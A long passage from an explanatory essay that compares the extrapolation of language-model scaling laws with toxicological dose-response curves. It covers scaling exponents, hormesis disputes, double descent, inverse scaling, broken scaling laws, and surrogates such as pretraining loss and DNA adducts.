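Zhao and Ren give a more general version in which the error within a cube is proportional to h^s, where s measures how smooth the target function is. If the loss depends on the squared error, the exponent is 2s/d, so scaling is faster for smoother functions and slower in higher dimensions. These calculations set an upper limit on the error, so the loss can fall faster if the function has a simple structure that the model can use.

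If the theory is right, it gives a strong reason to expect a long power law. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions. With 53 dimensions, a 100,000-fold increase in parameters makes the sides of the cubes only about a fifth shorter. Even a very large extrapolation in parameters is therefore a modest change in resolution, and Sharma and Kaplan expect the range of the power law to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The power law ends when the model's loss reaches the entropy of the data or the model runs out of training examples. It could also change earlier if the manifold is thin in some directions, like a pancake. Once the cubes are smaller than its thickness, the model has to divide up more dimensions, and progress slows.

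The theory did well in artificial tasks, where Sharma and Kaplan controlled the number of input features, and reasonably well on a set of small images. For language, they estimated the dimension from distances between the internal activations of a small version of GPT-2 and found at least 90, not 53. This doesn't contradict the theory, which requires only that the exponent be at least 4/d, or 0.044 for 90 dimensions, but such a loose bound is of little use for forecasting. When they used tokens from a single passage of text, the estimate was only about 7, so one number may not describe the manifold.

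The target of 53 dimensions is also doubtful because it comes from a fit without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and got a model-size exponent of 0.34, which would imply about 12 dimensions.

### Learning rarer features

Another group of theories attributes scaling to the many facts and skills that help a model predict text. Some, such as common grammar, matter in nearly every sentence, while others matter very rarely. Zhao and Ren rank these features from most to least common. They assume that the chance that an example contains the feature of rank r is proportional to r^(−ζ), and that the loss from not knowing it is proportional to r^(−β).

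After D examples, the model has probably seen the features whose expected count is at least one. Their number is proportional to D^(1/ζ). Adding up the losses from all the rarer features gives an excess loss proportional to that number raised to the power −(β − 1). The excess loss therefore falls as D^(−α), with

α = (β − 1)/ζ

For instance, if β = 1.3 and ζ = 1.5, α is 0.2. Ten times as much data reveals 4.6 times as many features, which leaves 63% of the excess loss.

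Here the end of the power law depends on the length of the list. If the list is infinite, the power law continues indefinitely. If it stops at feature R, the excess loss after learning r features is approximately proportional to

r^(−(β − 1)) − R^(−(β − 1))

The second term is a constant, so the early losses look like a power law with a floor below the true one. Suppose there are a million features and the largest run has learned 10,000. With the exponents above, the fitted curve can remain roughly right for another 1,000-fold increase in data. After that, the model has seen almost every feature and its loss levels off, but the fitted curve continues down towards a floor that no model can reach. We could not predict this from the early losses alone, and nobody has counted the features in natural language.

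Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tested a theory in which models learn indivisible skills, or "quanta", in order of how often they are useful. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the scaling exponent for model size is one less than the exponent for how skill frequency falls with rank. They measured a model-size exponent of 0.083 across six models from the open Pythia family, after excluding a seventh that did not fit the trend, so skill frequency should fall as r^(−1.083), where r is rank.

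To estimate the frequencies, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters would change to improve the prediction of each token. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. Subtracting one gives a scaling exponent of 0.24, and an uncertainty of 0.2 puts it between 0.04 and 0.44. A tenfold larger model would keep 91% of the excess loss if the exponent were 0.04, and 36% if it were 0.44. The result is compatible with the theory, but such a wide range makes it a weak test. When they tried the method on an artificial task with a known frequency exponent of 1.4, it returned about 1.1.

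Some theorists have tried to derive the power law in the features instead of assuming it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) obtains one from a general model of data and learning. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects scaling to Zipf's law, the regular decline in frequency from common words to rare ones, but leaves explaining the values of the exponents to later work.

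A power-law curve is weak evidence for any of these theories, because power laws can arise without rare features. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models with language-model architectures to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss followed one as the models and the amount of data grew. Power laws fitted the loss much better than exponential curves did.

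### Predicting an exponent before measuring it

Neither the manifold theory nor the feature theory has accurately predicted an exponent for a large language model in advance. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a success on small models. Its theory concerns how far back in a text a model can make use of context.

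The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). In a training set of D tokens, random noise in the estimate of such a link is proportional to D^(−1/2), so the model can detect links up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2c)). When the model uses the previous n tokens to predict the next one, its excess uncertainty falls as n^(−g). Substituting the longest detectable distance for n gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−g/(2c)).

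For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured learning curves over most of the range tested, although nobody had fitted the theory to those curves.

This is much better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, but the prediction partly depended on training, because estimating g required trained models, including some trained on the most data in the experiment. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia also has an uncertainty of 0.025, which matters in long extrapolations. After a thousandfold increase in data, the low end of that range (0.116) would leave 45% of the excess loss, and the high end (0.166) would leave 32%. The models made effective use of only a few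 tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues note that their theory is untested on trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose instead that the exponents are the same for almost any text. They attribute a loss term proportional to D^(−1/3) to the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. They also include two error terms, one inversely proportional to the model's width and the other to its depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the combined error falls as N^(−1/3). If N and D also grow in proportion as compute increases, the terms in N and D both fall as compute to the power −1/6.

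Liu and Gore show that these exponents fit existing runs from three model families, including Hoffmann and colleagues' data. This after-the-fact fit is a weak test, because separate fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data had already given data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. Changing the text while keeping the models the same is a better test. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with output from progressively simpler language models, the model-size exponent changed steadily, contrary to Liu and Gore's view. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, which doesn't match Liu and Gore's prediction of one-third or either of Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions.

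A reliable value for the exponent would be very useful, because the floor and the exponent are hard to estimate together. If the exponent were known, two runs 10,000-fold apart in compute, each with noise of 0.02 nats, would determine the floor to within about 0.03 nats. But the value has to be accurate. For the high-floor curve in the earlier example, using 1/6 instead of the true exponent of 0.15 puts the floor at 1.76 instead of 1.70, twice the error from noise.

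A mechanism justifies a longer extrapolation when researchers can measure what drives it beyond the range where they have measured the curve. This is rarely possible with cell division, because its changes at low doses are as hard to detect as the tumours. Links between tokens are more promising because counting them takes far less computation than training a model. Researchers could therefore count them in much larger collections of text than anyone has yet used for a scaling experiment.

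In the Wikipedia articles, the links between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it, which may be a warning against extrapolating. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the scaling exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts, and a larger training run could check this. The other quantity in their formula, g, still has to be estimated from trained models, so that part of the prediction is supported only within the range of those training runs.

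## Responses that reverse or bend outside the data

In most dose-response and scaling equations, harm always rises with dose and loss always falls with compute, but some real responses reverse. A small dose may reduce an effect that a large dose increases, and performance on a task may get worse as models grow, then improve as they grow further. A researcher who extrapolates past a reversal using data from only one side of it gets even the direction of the trend wrong.

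### Hormesis, thresholds and chance

In hormesis, a low dose has the opposite effect to a high dose. A herbicide that stops a weed growing at full strength may speed up its growth when heavily diluted. For a harmful effect such as tumours, a hormetic curve dips below the background rate before it rises. Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, call the dose at which the curve returns to the control level the zero equivalent point. Hormesis is not always beneficial. Cook and Calabrese give the example of a drug dose too low to kill an infection, which may stimulate the microbes enough to kill the patient.

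In 1989 the weed scientists Brain and Cousens published an equation that allows for hormesis:

y = c + (d − c + f·x) / (1 + (x/e)^b)

Here x is the dose, d is the response without any dose, and c is the response at very high doses. The constants e and b determine where the response falls and how steeply. The term f·x adds the stimulation. If f is zero, this is the ordinary logistic curve. If f is positive and b is greater than 1, the response can rise first and then fall. With c = 0, d = 100, e = 10, b = 3 and f = 10, plant growth as a percentage of the control looks like this:

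| Dose | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 119 | 133 | 100 | 33 | 8 |

An experiment with a control group and doses of 10, 20 and 40 would miss the peak and suggest a threshold. To distinguish hormesis from a threshold, researchers need several doses below the zero equivalent point. Under a threshold model these doses have no effect, so responses should scatter evenly around the control, whereas under hormesis most should lie on one side of it.

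Chance can also produce a dip below the control group at low doses in a small study. Suppose each animal has a 15% chance of developing tumours whatever the dose, and each group has 20 animals. A harmless dose then shows fewer tumours than the control group 41% of the time. Three harmless doses all do so 18% of the time, which is more often than if each had its own control group, because a shared control group with unusually many tumours makes all three look low. The disputed low-dose dip in ED01's bladder tumours also depended on the rate assumed for the controls.

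### The case that hormesis is common

The toxicologists Edward Calabrese and Linda Baldwin searched 20,285 articles in three journals for experiments that could reveal hormesis. To qualify, an experiment needed a control group, an effect that could go either way, a toxic response at some high dose, and at least two doses below the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), roughly the highest dose without detectable harm. *The frequency of U-shaped dose responses in the toxicological literature* (2001) reports that 668 dose-response curves met these conditions and that 245 (37%) showed hormesis. A curve counted as hormetic if it passed any of three tests: a statistically significant low-dose response in the hormetic direction, a low-dose response in that direction whose error bars did not overlap the control's, or three low-dose responses, each at least 10% from the control in that direction.

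In *The Hormetic Dose-Response Model is more common than the Threshold Model*, Calabrese and Baldwin (2002) pooled about 1,800 individual doses below the no-observed-adverse-effect level. The threshold model predicts about as many responses above the control as below it. They found 2.5 responses above the control for every one below, and the average response was 115% of the control. In a commentary in *Nature*, Calabrese and Baldwin (2003) wrote that the hormetic model "is the rule".

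The ratio does not support that conclusion. *Ad hoc and Fast Forward* (Mushak, 2009) cites a calculation in which half of all curves are hormetic and half have thresholds. If all low doses on hormetic curves and half of those on threshold curves give responses above the control, the ratio of responses above the control to responses below it is 3 to 1. Under the same assumptions, if a share h of the curves is hormetic, the ratio is (1 + h)/(1 − h). A ratio of 2.5 gives h = 43%, which is close to the 37% from the earlier count and still a minority.

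Calabrese's team took its largest data set from a US National Cancer Institute screen of 2,189 possible cancer drugs. The institute's researchers had tested each compound twice at five concentrations on 13 strains of yeast, producing 56,914 curves. The threshold model predicts that average growth below the toxic threshold will match that of untreated yeast. Calabrese's team found higher average growth at concentrations below the estimated threshold, and hormetic patterns appeared about four times as often as expected by chance. *Quantification of Hormesis in Anticancer-Agent Dose-Responses* (2009) puts the average peak of the hormetic curves at 27% above the control, at a concentration 3.7 times lower than the toxic threshold.

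That paper also reports that 52.5% of the compounds were hormetic in at least one strain. Each compound had 13 chances to meet that standard, which inflates the figure. The 4,548 hormetic curves amount to at most 16% of all combinations of compound and strain, although not every combination met the entry criteria. The better evidence is that 24 compounds were hormetic in all 13 strains. If hormesis occurred independently in 16% of combinations, even one such compound would be extraordinarily unlikely. Random noise can't explain these 24, though a systematic error in the controls might.

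### Disputes over the evidence

Kenny Crump, whose work on additivity supports linear extrapolation, argued that one plausible way of processing the control measurements in the yeast data would create apparent hormesis where none existed. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis: A Conversation with a Critic*, replied that the original investigators had confirmed in writing that they did not process the data that way. This makes Crump's explanation less likely, but nobody can check it directly because the institute kept only summaries and the original data are lost.

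Another dispute concerns the 37% figure. Mushak counted only the 74 curves that passed a test of statistical significance and divided by all 668 curves to get 11%. Calabrese objected that only 213 of the curves had a significance test, so the right figure was 74 out of 213, or 35%. Mushak (2010), in *Hormesis: A Brief Reply to an Advocate*, answered that the denominator depends on the question. Calabrese's denominator is better for estimating how often hormesis occurs, because a curve without a test could not have passed.

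Kitchin and Drane (2005), in *A critique of the use of hormesis in risk assessment*, argue that a search through many data sets will find some hormesis by chance, since 100 tests at the usual 5% level produce about five false positives. Chance can't account for most of the 35%, however. With two to four low doses per curve, and half of the false positives in the hormetic direction, it would produce apparent hormesis in only about 5 to 10% of curves. Kitchin and Drane also stress that 99.6% of the 20,285 articles showed no evidence of hormesis. This is a poor argument because nearly all of those articles lacked a suitable experiment.

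The way the curves were selected is a more serious problem. Mushak found that 141 of the 251 curves from one journal came from nine articles, so the evidence is much less varied than one would expect from 251 curves. Calabrese checked for duplicate entries and found none, but different curves from the same laboratory can still share a fault.

In *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (2005), Thayer, Melnick and colleagues object to using the NOAEL as the dividing line because it comes from the same noisy data. If a harmless dose looks toxic by chance, researchers may set the NOAEL below it and so exclude it from the comparison, but a harmless dose that looks beneficial by chance stays in. Calabrese points to a bias in the other direction, because doses just below the NOAEL often have slight toxic effects that hide any stimulation.

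The choice of endpoint, the effect researchers measure, can also create hormesis. In rats given the dioxin TCDD, tumours of the liver, lung, tongue and nose became more common, while tumours of the pituitary, uterus, breast, pancreas and adrenal gland became rarer. According to Thayer and colleagues, no single type reversed direction, and the dip appeared only when Calabrese added the types together. For example, if one type falls from 30 cases to 20 and then 18 as the dose rises, and another rises from 0 to 2 and then 20, the totals are 30, 22 and 38. The pathologists had also examined the low- and middle-dose rats less thoroughly than the others, which by itself would produce a dip.

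### From a real effect to a regulatory default

Shrader-Frechette (2008), in *Ideological toxicology*, accepts that hormesis occurs but denies that it is general or that regulators should assume it by default. Even if it were general, that would not justify the default, because a substance can be beneficial at one endpoint and harmful at another. In one study, rats given low doses of cadmium had significantly more prostate tumours and fewer testicular tumours, though the decrease was not statistically significant. *Hormesis: implications for cancer risk assessment* (2006) examined four carcinogens with reported hormesis, including cadmium and dioxin. For each, the study that found hormesis in one organ also found either other organs without it or similar carcinogens that did not cause it.

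Cook and Calabrese agree that regulators should count every effect, and they use alcohol as an example. In a study of Japanese men, moderate drinkers had about 175 fewer deaths than expected from all causes, but 7 more from injuries. That benefit now looks doubtful, because in 2023 Jinhui Zhao, Tim Stockwell and colleagues pooled 107 studies and found no significant reduction in mortality among light drinkers after adjusting for differences between the studies. Even a real benefit to the drinker would not protect a fetus. Thayer and colleagues cite evidence of behavioural problems in children whose mothers drank as little as half a drink a day during pregnancy.

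People also differ in sensitivity. In the example above, growth peaks at a dose of 5 and returns to normal at 10. If a sensitive group responds the same way at a third of the dose, a dose of 5 cuts its growth by 43%. Cook and Calabrese would set the limit below the sensitive group's zero equivalent point, here 3.3, where the others still gain 29%. This works if regulators know both curves, but they use a default for chemicals whose low-dose curves they don't know. Cook and Calabrese acknowledge that the sensitive group showed no hormesis in about 20% of cases.

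Exposure to several chemicals makes a hormetic default even riskier. Shrader-Frechette notes that, by Calabrese and Baldwin's estimate, the hormetic peak lies on average at a fifth of the NOAEL. Five equally potent chemicals with additive effects, each at its hormetic peak, could therefore together reach the NOAEL. Cook and Calabrese reply that needlessly strict limits sacrifice a health benefit, which is true wherever the benefit is real. But *Hormesis: A New Religion?* (Thayer, Melnick and colleagues, 2006) quotes its opponents' estimate that accounting for hormesis would raise cancer-based limits 100- to 200-fold. If the assumption were wrong for a particular carcinogen, the harm would fall on the people exposed to it. A hormetic default would also be wrong more often than right if untested chemicals resembled Calabrese and Baldwin's sample, where the rate of hormesis was 37%.

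### When a larger model does worse

Double descent is the best-understood reversal in machine learning. As a model gets larger, its error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose a model has p adjustable weights, one for each of p independent random inputs, and learns from n noisy examples. If many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Noise in the training examples then adds an average error, in units of the noise variance, of

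p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1

n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the added error is:

| Weights (p) | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

At p = 100, only one set of weights fits all the examples, and these weights may have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights there are many exact fits, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly. A researcher who had tested only 20 to 90 weights would have seen the error grow faster and faster, with no sign of the later fall. (Total error also includes whatever real pattern the model fails to learn.)

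Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape in 2019 in neural networks for image recognition and translation. In some cases, quadrupling the number of training examples made a model worse because it moved the peak to that model's size. Language-model pretraining largely avoids the problem because models see most text only once and have little chance to memorise it, but repeating data can bring the problem back. Danny Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like a model half its size.

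A different reversal occurs in downstream performance. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse, and its organisers selected eleven. In one task, models were told to complete a famous saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. In another, models had to decide whether a bet had been wise, after examples in which every wise bet had also paid off. Larger models more often based their answer on the bet's result instead of its odds.

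The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had tested models trained with up to about 5×10^23 FLOP. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with five times as much compute. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, and rose on the remaining one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models can do the intended task instead. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the distractor task leads to the wrong one. If a medium-sized model guesses on 20% of questions, does the distractor task on 72% and does the intended task on 8%, its accuracy is 18%, compared with 50% from guessing alone. A larger model that never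 guesses and does the intended task on 90% of questions scores 90%. Some hormesis has a similar explanation. Cook and Calabrese describe substances that act on two types of receptor with opposite effects, where one type responds at lower doses than the other.

GPT-4 answered every question in the betting task correctly in 2023, after OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Current models have had far more training, including training to follow instructions, so most of the original tasks should now be easy for them. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues found related failures in leading models of the time, which became less accurate on some tasks when they reasoned for longer before answering. For example, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details in simple counting questions.

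### A scaling law with a break

A power law with a floor can't represent any of these reversals, because it only ever falls. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose an equation that can change slope at one or more "breaks". With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or error and x is the quantity researchers scale up, such as compute. The constant a is the floor, and d is the location of the break. Far below d, the last factor is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If that sum is negative, the curve turns upwards. The smaller the constant f, the sharper the break. Double descent needs two breaks, one for each turn.

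Caballero and colleagues compared this form with four simpler ones on existing data, fitting each to the smaller training sets and predicting the results for larger ones. The broken law extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image-recognition tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. In one image task its typical error was 0.7%, against 13% for a power law with a floor. The gain was much smaller for the pretraining loss of a billion-parameter language model, where the error was 0.10% for the broken law and 0.17% for the power law. On some tasks the extra constants made the predictions worse, including one where the broken law's error was 21% and the power law's was 13%.

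Their own experiment shows the method's limits. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. Accuracy started to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but their equation predicted the later results only when the fit included training sets of at least 720. They then simulated data without any noise, as if they had unlimited runs, and the fit still needed points up to 415. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break far enough beyond the largest run.

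The equation shows why. With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and a fairly sharp break (f = 0.2), the excess loss at a tenth of the break's compute differs from that of an unbroken power law by less than one part in a million. No realistic number of repeated runs could detect that difference. At 100 times the break's compute, the excess loss is 60% lower than the unbroken power law predicts. A more gradual break is easier to detect early. With f = 1, the difference at a tenth of the break's compute is already about 2%.

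Brain and Cousens's equation has the same limitation. It can fit the growth at doses of 0, 10, 20 and 40 exactly while producing a peak at a dose of 5, where there are no data. A threshold curve can fit those four points equally well without a peak. A flexible equation can describe a bend in the data, but any bend it produces outside the data comes from the form of the equation. A toxicologist can test for the peak by giving another group of plants a dose of 5, whereas a scaling researcher has to train a larger model and may learn of a break only afterwards, as with the recent change of slope in OpenAI's loss record.

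In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the broken law to several quantities at once, including parameters, training data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. They add terms for overfitting and badly chosen settings, either of which can make the loss rise again, and report considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier equations gave. They argue that adding relevant variables never makes a prediction worse. That holds if the relationship between the variables is known, but researchers have to estimate every added constant from a limited number of runs.

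The unified law could still help with breaks that move. For example, it allows the amount of data at which a break occurs to depend on model size. If the break occurs early in small models, researchers can measure how it shifts with model size and estimate where it will occur in a larger model.

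## When the measured quantity is not the outcome of interest

Even a correctly extrapolated curve can mislead if it describes the wrong quantity. Doctors, toxicologists and AI developers often measure a substitute because the outcome they care about is rare, slow to appear or expensive to observe. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, DNA damage for cancer, and pretraining loss for what a model can do.

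A surrogate can be closely associated with an outcome and still fail to predict how a treatment will affect that outcome. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

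In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once researchers know a patient's value on the surrogate, also knowing the patient's treatment should not help them predict the outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this test badly, since patients who took the heart drugs had fewer of them but died more often. Extrapolation also requires the relation between surrogate and outcome to stay the same outside the observed range.

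### DNA damage and tumours in trout

In an experiment on 40,800 rainbow trout, Bailey and colleagues measured both a surrogate (DNA adducts) and the outcome of interest (tumours) at unusually low doses. They fed the fish between 0 and 225 parts per million of dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, a carcinogen found in smoke, for four weeks. They then examined some livers for adducts, which are places where the carcinogen has bound to DNA. The remaining fish returned to a normal diet for nine months before the researchers looked for tumours, and pathologists confirmed the suspected ones.

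The number of adducts was proportional to the dose raised to the power 1.31, so cutting the dose tenfold reduced this damage about 20-fold. Tumour incidence fell even faster. Bailey and colleagues tried nine equations on the liver tumour data. Three fitted well, and all three fell further below a straight line as the dose decreased.

Compared with these curves, the standard straight-line method was 500 to 1,500 times more cautious. Extrapolating from the adducts gives a result in between, roughly as follows:

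| Basis for the extrapolation | Cut in dose that takes the risk from 10% to one in a million |
|---|---|
| Risk proportional to dose | 100,000-fold |
| Risk proportional to DNA adducts | 6,600-fold |
| Curves fitted to the tumours | 70- to 200-fold |

Using adducts to estimate risk would have moved a regulator's estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. At a hundredth of the dose that gives a 10% risk, the number of adducts is about 420 times lower. If risk were proportional to adducts, it would be about 240 in a million at that dose, but the estimate from the tumour curves is roughly one in a million. One possible reason is that high doses also injure the liver and make surviving cells divide, which gives adducts more chances to become permanent mutations.

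The lowest-dose results are imprecise despite the experiment's size. Bailey and colleagues found only two excess tumours per 10,000 fish at the lowest dose. *Indoles Derived From Glucobrassicin*, a review of cancer prevention research, gives the historical background rate of liver tumours in trout as 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 unexposed fish would have about ten tumours, give or take three, so an excess of two could easily be chance. The evidence for a bend comes from the whole series of doses.

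Bailey and colleagues described their results as specific to the animal, the carcinogen and the protocol. The same group had used trout to study aflatoxin B1, a carcinogen produced by mould that also damages DNA. *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food*, a European safety review, reports that tumours in those experiments rose linearly with dose up to 110 micrograms per kilogram of feed. So a regulator could not assume a bend for every carcinogen that damages DNA, even in trout.

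Trout and people have different background rates of cancer, which matters for Crump and colleagues' additivity argument. Liver cancer is rare in unexposed trout, so a carcinogen has little existing disease to add to. Around 40% of people develop cancer at some point, and many inhale chemicals related to dibenzo[a,l]pyrene from smoke and traffic. If dibenzo[a,l]pyrene adds to processes that already cause human cancers, the human curve could be close to linear at doses where the trout curve is steep. Four weeks of exposure in young fish also provides little evidence about decades of exposure in people.

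Drawing a straight line down from high doses can also underestimate the risk at low doses. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, studied tumours caused by single doses of the carcinogen DMBA. Some of the mice then received a promoter, a treatment that encourages damaged cells to grow into tumours. Among these mice, a dose 30 times smaller reduced the effect only threefold, so a straight line from the high doses would have underestimated the low-dose risk by a factor of ten or more. Without a promoter, the effect fell much faster than the dose. The shape of the curve depended on what happened to the mice after the initial DNA damage, so measuring that damage alone would not have been enough to predict it.

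### From loss to a task score

AI developers treat pretraining loss as a surrogate because it follows smoother trends than task scores do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives another reason in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques developers use to build AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare models by their loss.

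There is good evidence that loss corresponds to capability when the pretraining data stays the same. In their 2026 review, Lourie and colleagues describe experiments in which this held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even how text is split into tokens. Within those limits, loss comes close to passing Prentice's test.

To forecast a score, developers usually proceed in two steps. They first extrapolate loss from compute, as in earlier examples, and then convert the predicted loss L into accuracy with a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

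accuracy = g + (a − g) / (1 + exp((L − L_mid)/w))

Here g is the accuracy from guessing, a is the highest achievable accuracy, L_mid is the loss at the midpoint between them, and w sets how gradually accuracy rises. Suppose a test has four possible answers per question, so that g is 25%, and that a = 100%, L_mid = 2.14 and w = 0.05. With the loss curve from the first worked example, an error of 0.02 nats has very different consequences at different scales:

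| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 higher | Accuracy as predicted | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 26.6% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 55.1% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 89.4% | 92.5% | 94.8% |

An error of 0.02 nats is about 1% of the total loss and no larger than the chance variation between runs. It changes accuracy by about one point at 10^21 FLOP but by more than seven points at 10^22 FLOP.

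Developers also have to estimate the sigmoid from their small runs, which can be the harder part. If the largest of these runs used 10^21 FLOP, they all score between 25% and 28%. On a test with 1,000 questions, random variation typically moves a score by 1.4 points, so these results would barely show that accuracy had started to rise and could not show where the midpoint is.

Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts were within 0.7%, also forecast task error, averaged over 17 tasks. They used a simpler curve in which error falls exponentially as loss falls. Predicting the average error of their two large models took about a twentieth of those models' compute, while predicting the loss took a three-hundredth. Predictions for single tasks were less reliable, because averaging cancels out some of the irregularities in individual tasks.

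OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability in 2023 also had a shorter reach than its forecast of the loss. It used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, while the loss forecast used at most a ten-thousandth. The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and OpenAI reported an approximate power law in compute C:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Taking its logarithm makes an improvement from 1% to 2% count as much as one from 50% to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six difficulty groups based on smaller models' performance, and recorded its predictions before training finished. It described its prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and those for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on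 the easiest problems.

The forecast was impressive, but the method works only for problems that even the small models occasionally solve. If a small model fails every attempt, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined. The method therefore cannot forecast performance on tasks that no small model can solve yet, which are often the tasks safety planners most want to know about.

Such successes are not typical of downstream tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance varies with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The 39% is not a fixed limit on forecasting, because a task would fit poorly if all the tested models were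 still guessing.

In 2026 Michael Hu and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, responded by dropping the fixed equation. They trained a neural network, NeuNeu (short for Neural Neural Scaling Laws), on the training histories of openly available models. To forecast a model's accuracy on a task, NeuNeu uses the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, which contain information that is lost in averaging. Over 66 tasks its predictions were off by 2.04 percentage points on average, compared with 3.29 for sigmoid-shaped scaling laws.

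NeuNeu also worked for model families and tasks it had not seen in training, which is a better test than fitting old curves more closely. It reduces the error by more than a third, but it still needs future models to resemble past ones, because a network trained on the histories of open models has no examples of a larger model that learns in a new way.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

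Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model may improve steadily at each token but get no credit under a strict scoring rule until every token is right.

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the chance per token raised to the 20th power:

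| Chance of getting each token right | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fully correct answer | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees a model go from almost useless to fairly reliable, even though its chance of getting each token right rose by less than a quarter. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that giving partial credit on arithmetic tasks made the improvement look much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that grades multiple-choice answers.

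One reply is that the strict, all-or-nothing score is often closer to what people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, and an attacker who gets one step of a procedure wrong may fail. Partial credit makes progress easier to extrapolate, but it is also a surrogate, and a forecaster still has to convert it into the chance of complete success.

Another reply is that smoother scores do not always restore predictability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by all three of the original authors, provides some of the evidence. The researchers examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed its training compute, first using the logarithm of the probability the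 model gave to the correct answer, then again after each step that turns this probability into a mark.

On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between log probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Considering only the answers on offer and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one reduced that share to 40%. Marking each question as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities of all the answers, did not restore the correlation.

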